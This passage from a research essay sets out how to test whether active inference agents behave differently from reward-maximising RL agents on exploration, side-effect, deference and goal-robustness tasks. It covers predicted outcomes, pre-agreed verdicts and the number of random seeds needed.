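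All the agents should also plan closed-loop. Otherwise, the information bonus could partly compensate for the limits of open-loop planning. Small coding choices also matter. Wei shows that if an agent predicts whole paths of states, instead of a separate distribution for each step, EFE planning turns into an approximation called QMDP. Under QMDP, the agent plans as if it will see the true state at the next step, so it has no reason to gather information.

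Experimenters can control for computation by fixing the number of simulated steps per decision. They should also report the time taken because, as Wei points out, calculating information gain can itself require a lot of computation.

A fair test would tune each objective by trying the same number of settings, on games excluded from the final scores. On Gameworld, AXIOM's developers tried 12 combinations of planning settings, while BBF and DreamerV3 mostly kept their published settings.

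### Four objectives and two sources of preferences

The experiment needs four agents, all with a preference distribution proportional to exp(β*R*), so that they value outcomes on the same scale.

| Agent | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | β times the expected reward |
| Reward plus information gain | The same, plus information about things that stay fixed, such as the rules of the game or which layout it is in |
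| Exact EFE | Minus the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, minus ambiguity, plus information about the model's parameters |
| Rewritten EFE | The same quantity as exact EFE, supplied to an RL planner as a reward on beliefs |

Exact EFE differs from reward plus information gain because it also favours varied outcomes when there is nothing left to learn, as in the dial example.

The last two agents should behave identically, because their formulas are rearrangements of each other. With the dial at 0.731 and β equal to 1, for example, exact EFE is zero, and the rewritten form also gives zero, by adding −0.582 for the log preference to 0.582 for the information gain. The formulas are equal in any environment, so agreement between these agents only shows that the experimenters wrote the code correctly. If both agents use the same planner and random numbers, one run is enough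 for the check, and a single different action reveals an error.

Experimenters should test each of the other three objectives with both hand-set and learned preferences. For the learned ones, they would estimate a preference distribution from one set of recordings, freeze it and give it to every agent. If the agents instead learned preferences from their own experience, the objective would affect what they observed and therefore which preferences they learned. That effect is worth studying in a separate experiment.

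The effect of learning preferences from people could depend on the objective. Suppose people broke the vase in 10% of the recordings, so the agents learn a preference of 0.9 for "intact" and 0.1 for "broken". They then choose between a safe route and an equally long one with a 10% chance of breaking the vase. The formulas imply that the expected-reward agent favours the safe route by 0.220 nats, while the exact EFE agent favours the risky route by 0.105 nats because it reproduces the recorded accident rate exactly. Outcome matching could therefore lead an agent to repeat the carelessness of the people it learned from, which maximising the log preference would remove.

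### What each objective predicts

The predictions below follow from the calculations for the coin, the dial, the vase, the off-switch game and CoinRun. They assume hand-set preferences, β = 1 and agents that already know how their environment works.

| Behaviour | Measure | Expected reward | Reward plus information gain | Exact EFE, original or rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Most reward the agent gives up to learn the result of an irrelevant coin toss | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
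| Outcome matching | Probability of outcome A that the agent sets on the dial | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Side effects | Choice between a safe route and an equally long one with a 50% chance of breaking a vase, if the preferences ignore the vase | No preference | No preference | Risky route |
| Deference | Human error rate above which the agent acts without permission | 0.40 | About 0.255 | About 0.255 |
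| Goal robustness | Most reward the agent gives up to ask whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level | 0.1 | 0.793 | 0.793 |

The deference figures are for an act with a 60% chance of being worth 2 and a 40% chance of being worth −2, where acting reveals which it was. They hold only if the model treats the human's mistakes as noise in the signal.

More familiar measures would not separate the objectives. If the agents' preferences ignore the box in Leike and colleagues' gridworld, all the agents are likely to push it into the corner. If the agents have all learned that the goal is the end of the level, they are likely to run past the coin. Experimenters should still record these outcomes, along with how often each agent completes its task, since an agent that does nothing can look safe.

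The value of β matters as much as the choice of objective. AXIOM's weight on information gain corresponds to a β of 10, which almost removes the difference on the dial and cuts the reward an agent would give up over the coin toss to a tenth. In the vase test, however, the two routes earn the same reward, so the 0.693 nats of unpredictability determine the choice at any β. Experimenters should therefore run the tests at a β of 1, where the differences are easiest to see, and again at the values designers use.

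### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

Both sides can fit almost any result to their view after the fact, so they should agree on the verdicts before the runs begin.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Exact EFE and its rewritten form act identically | The code is correct. The strong relabelling claim still rests on the proof. |
| They act differently | The code or an approximation is wrong, and the other results must wait |
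| At designers' usual settings, exact EFE matches reward plus information gain, and both differ from expected reward | Supports the weak claim |
| At those settings, exact EFE differs from reward plus information gain in the predicted direction | Counts against the weak claim and leaves the strong one untouched |
| All the objectives lead to the same behaviour | Supports neither claim, because the tasks did not test the objective |
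| Changing the preferences or the planner matters more than changing the objective | Supports neither claim, but tells designers where to look for safer behaviour |

If exact EFE did differ from reward plus information gain, an RL agent with a further bonus for unpredictable outcomes would still behave the same way as the active inference agent. But the need for that further bonus would show that a curiosity bonus alone does not describe the active inference agent.

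### How many runs the experiment needs

Scores vary from seed to seed even when nothing else changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO, a policy gradient method, on Half Cheetah with identical settings. When the experimenters split these runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly on a standard test (*p* = 0.0016).

AXIOM's results in Hunt show how much this matters for the question of the objective. With information gain, AXIOM scored 206 on average with a standard deviation of 20. Without it, AXIOM scored 216 with a standard deviation of 11. Each version had ten seeds, so the standard error of the difference is

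$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{10}+\frac{11^2}{10}} = 7.2$$

The difference of 10 points is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 28% of the time.

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of seeds for each agent is then

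$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85\times(20^2+11^2)}{10^2} \approx 41$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and Δ is the true difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, applies the same formula to success rates that vary by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per agent, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99, which the guide says almost nobody runs.

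The same calculation for other Gameworld games, taking the observed effect of information gain as the true one, gives very different numbers.

| Game | Difference without information gain | Seeds needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce | −19 | 12 |
| Gold | +17 | 17 |
| Hunt | +10 | 41 |
| Explode | +10 | 91 |
| Impact | −8 | 885 |

Observed differences are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing the number of seeds. It is better to set Δ to the smallest difference that would change the verdict. Running 885 seeds to test whether information gain adds 8 points in Impact is unnecessary if 8 points would not matter to either side.

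The weak claim also needs evidence that two agents are alike, and failing to find a difference does not provide it. The AXIOM paper reported no significant difference between planning with 64 plans and with 512, but it used only three seeds per setting. If scores varied as much as they did in Hunt, three seeds would reliably reveal only differences of about 46 points or more. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out a larger difference. If the two versions of AXIOM are equally good at Hunt, showing that they are within 10 points of each other would take about 45 seeds each.

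These formulas assume that the averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test and for a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores. They warn that the estimated error rates are inaccurate when a test's assumptions don't hold. This is a risk for tasks like CartPole, where a few collapsed runs dominated the averages. For such tasks, experimenters should show every run as well as the mean.

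Running more seeds does not fix an unfair comparison. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, note that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and that common practice in RL yields weak statistical evidence. Testing many measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. With one independent test in each of ten games and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Experimenters should name one main measure for each behaviour beforehand and correct for the number of tests.

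The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. Three objectives, two sources of preferences and 45 seeds make 270 runs for each game. In Soothsayer's rerun, 10,000 steps took 79 minutes on average, so 270 runs of that length would take about 15 days on one machine. The coin, dial and vase tests need far less computing time, because an agent that knows such a small world and plans exactly makes the same choice every time unless its options tie. Running those tests first would show whether the objectives differ as predicted before anyone starts the larger experiment.
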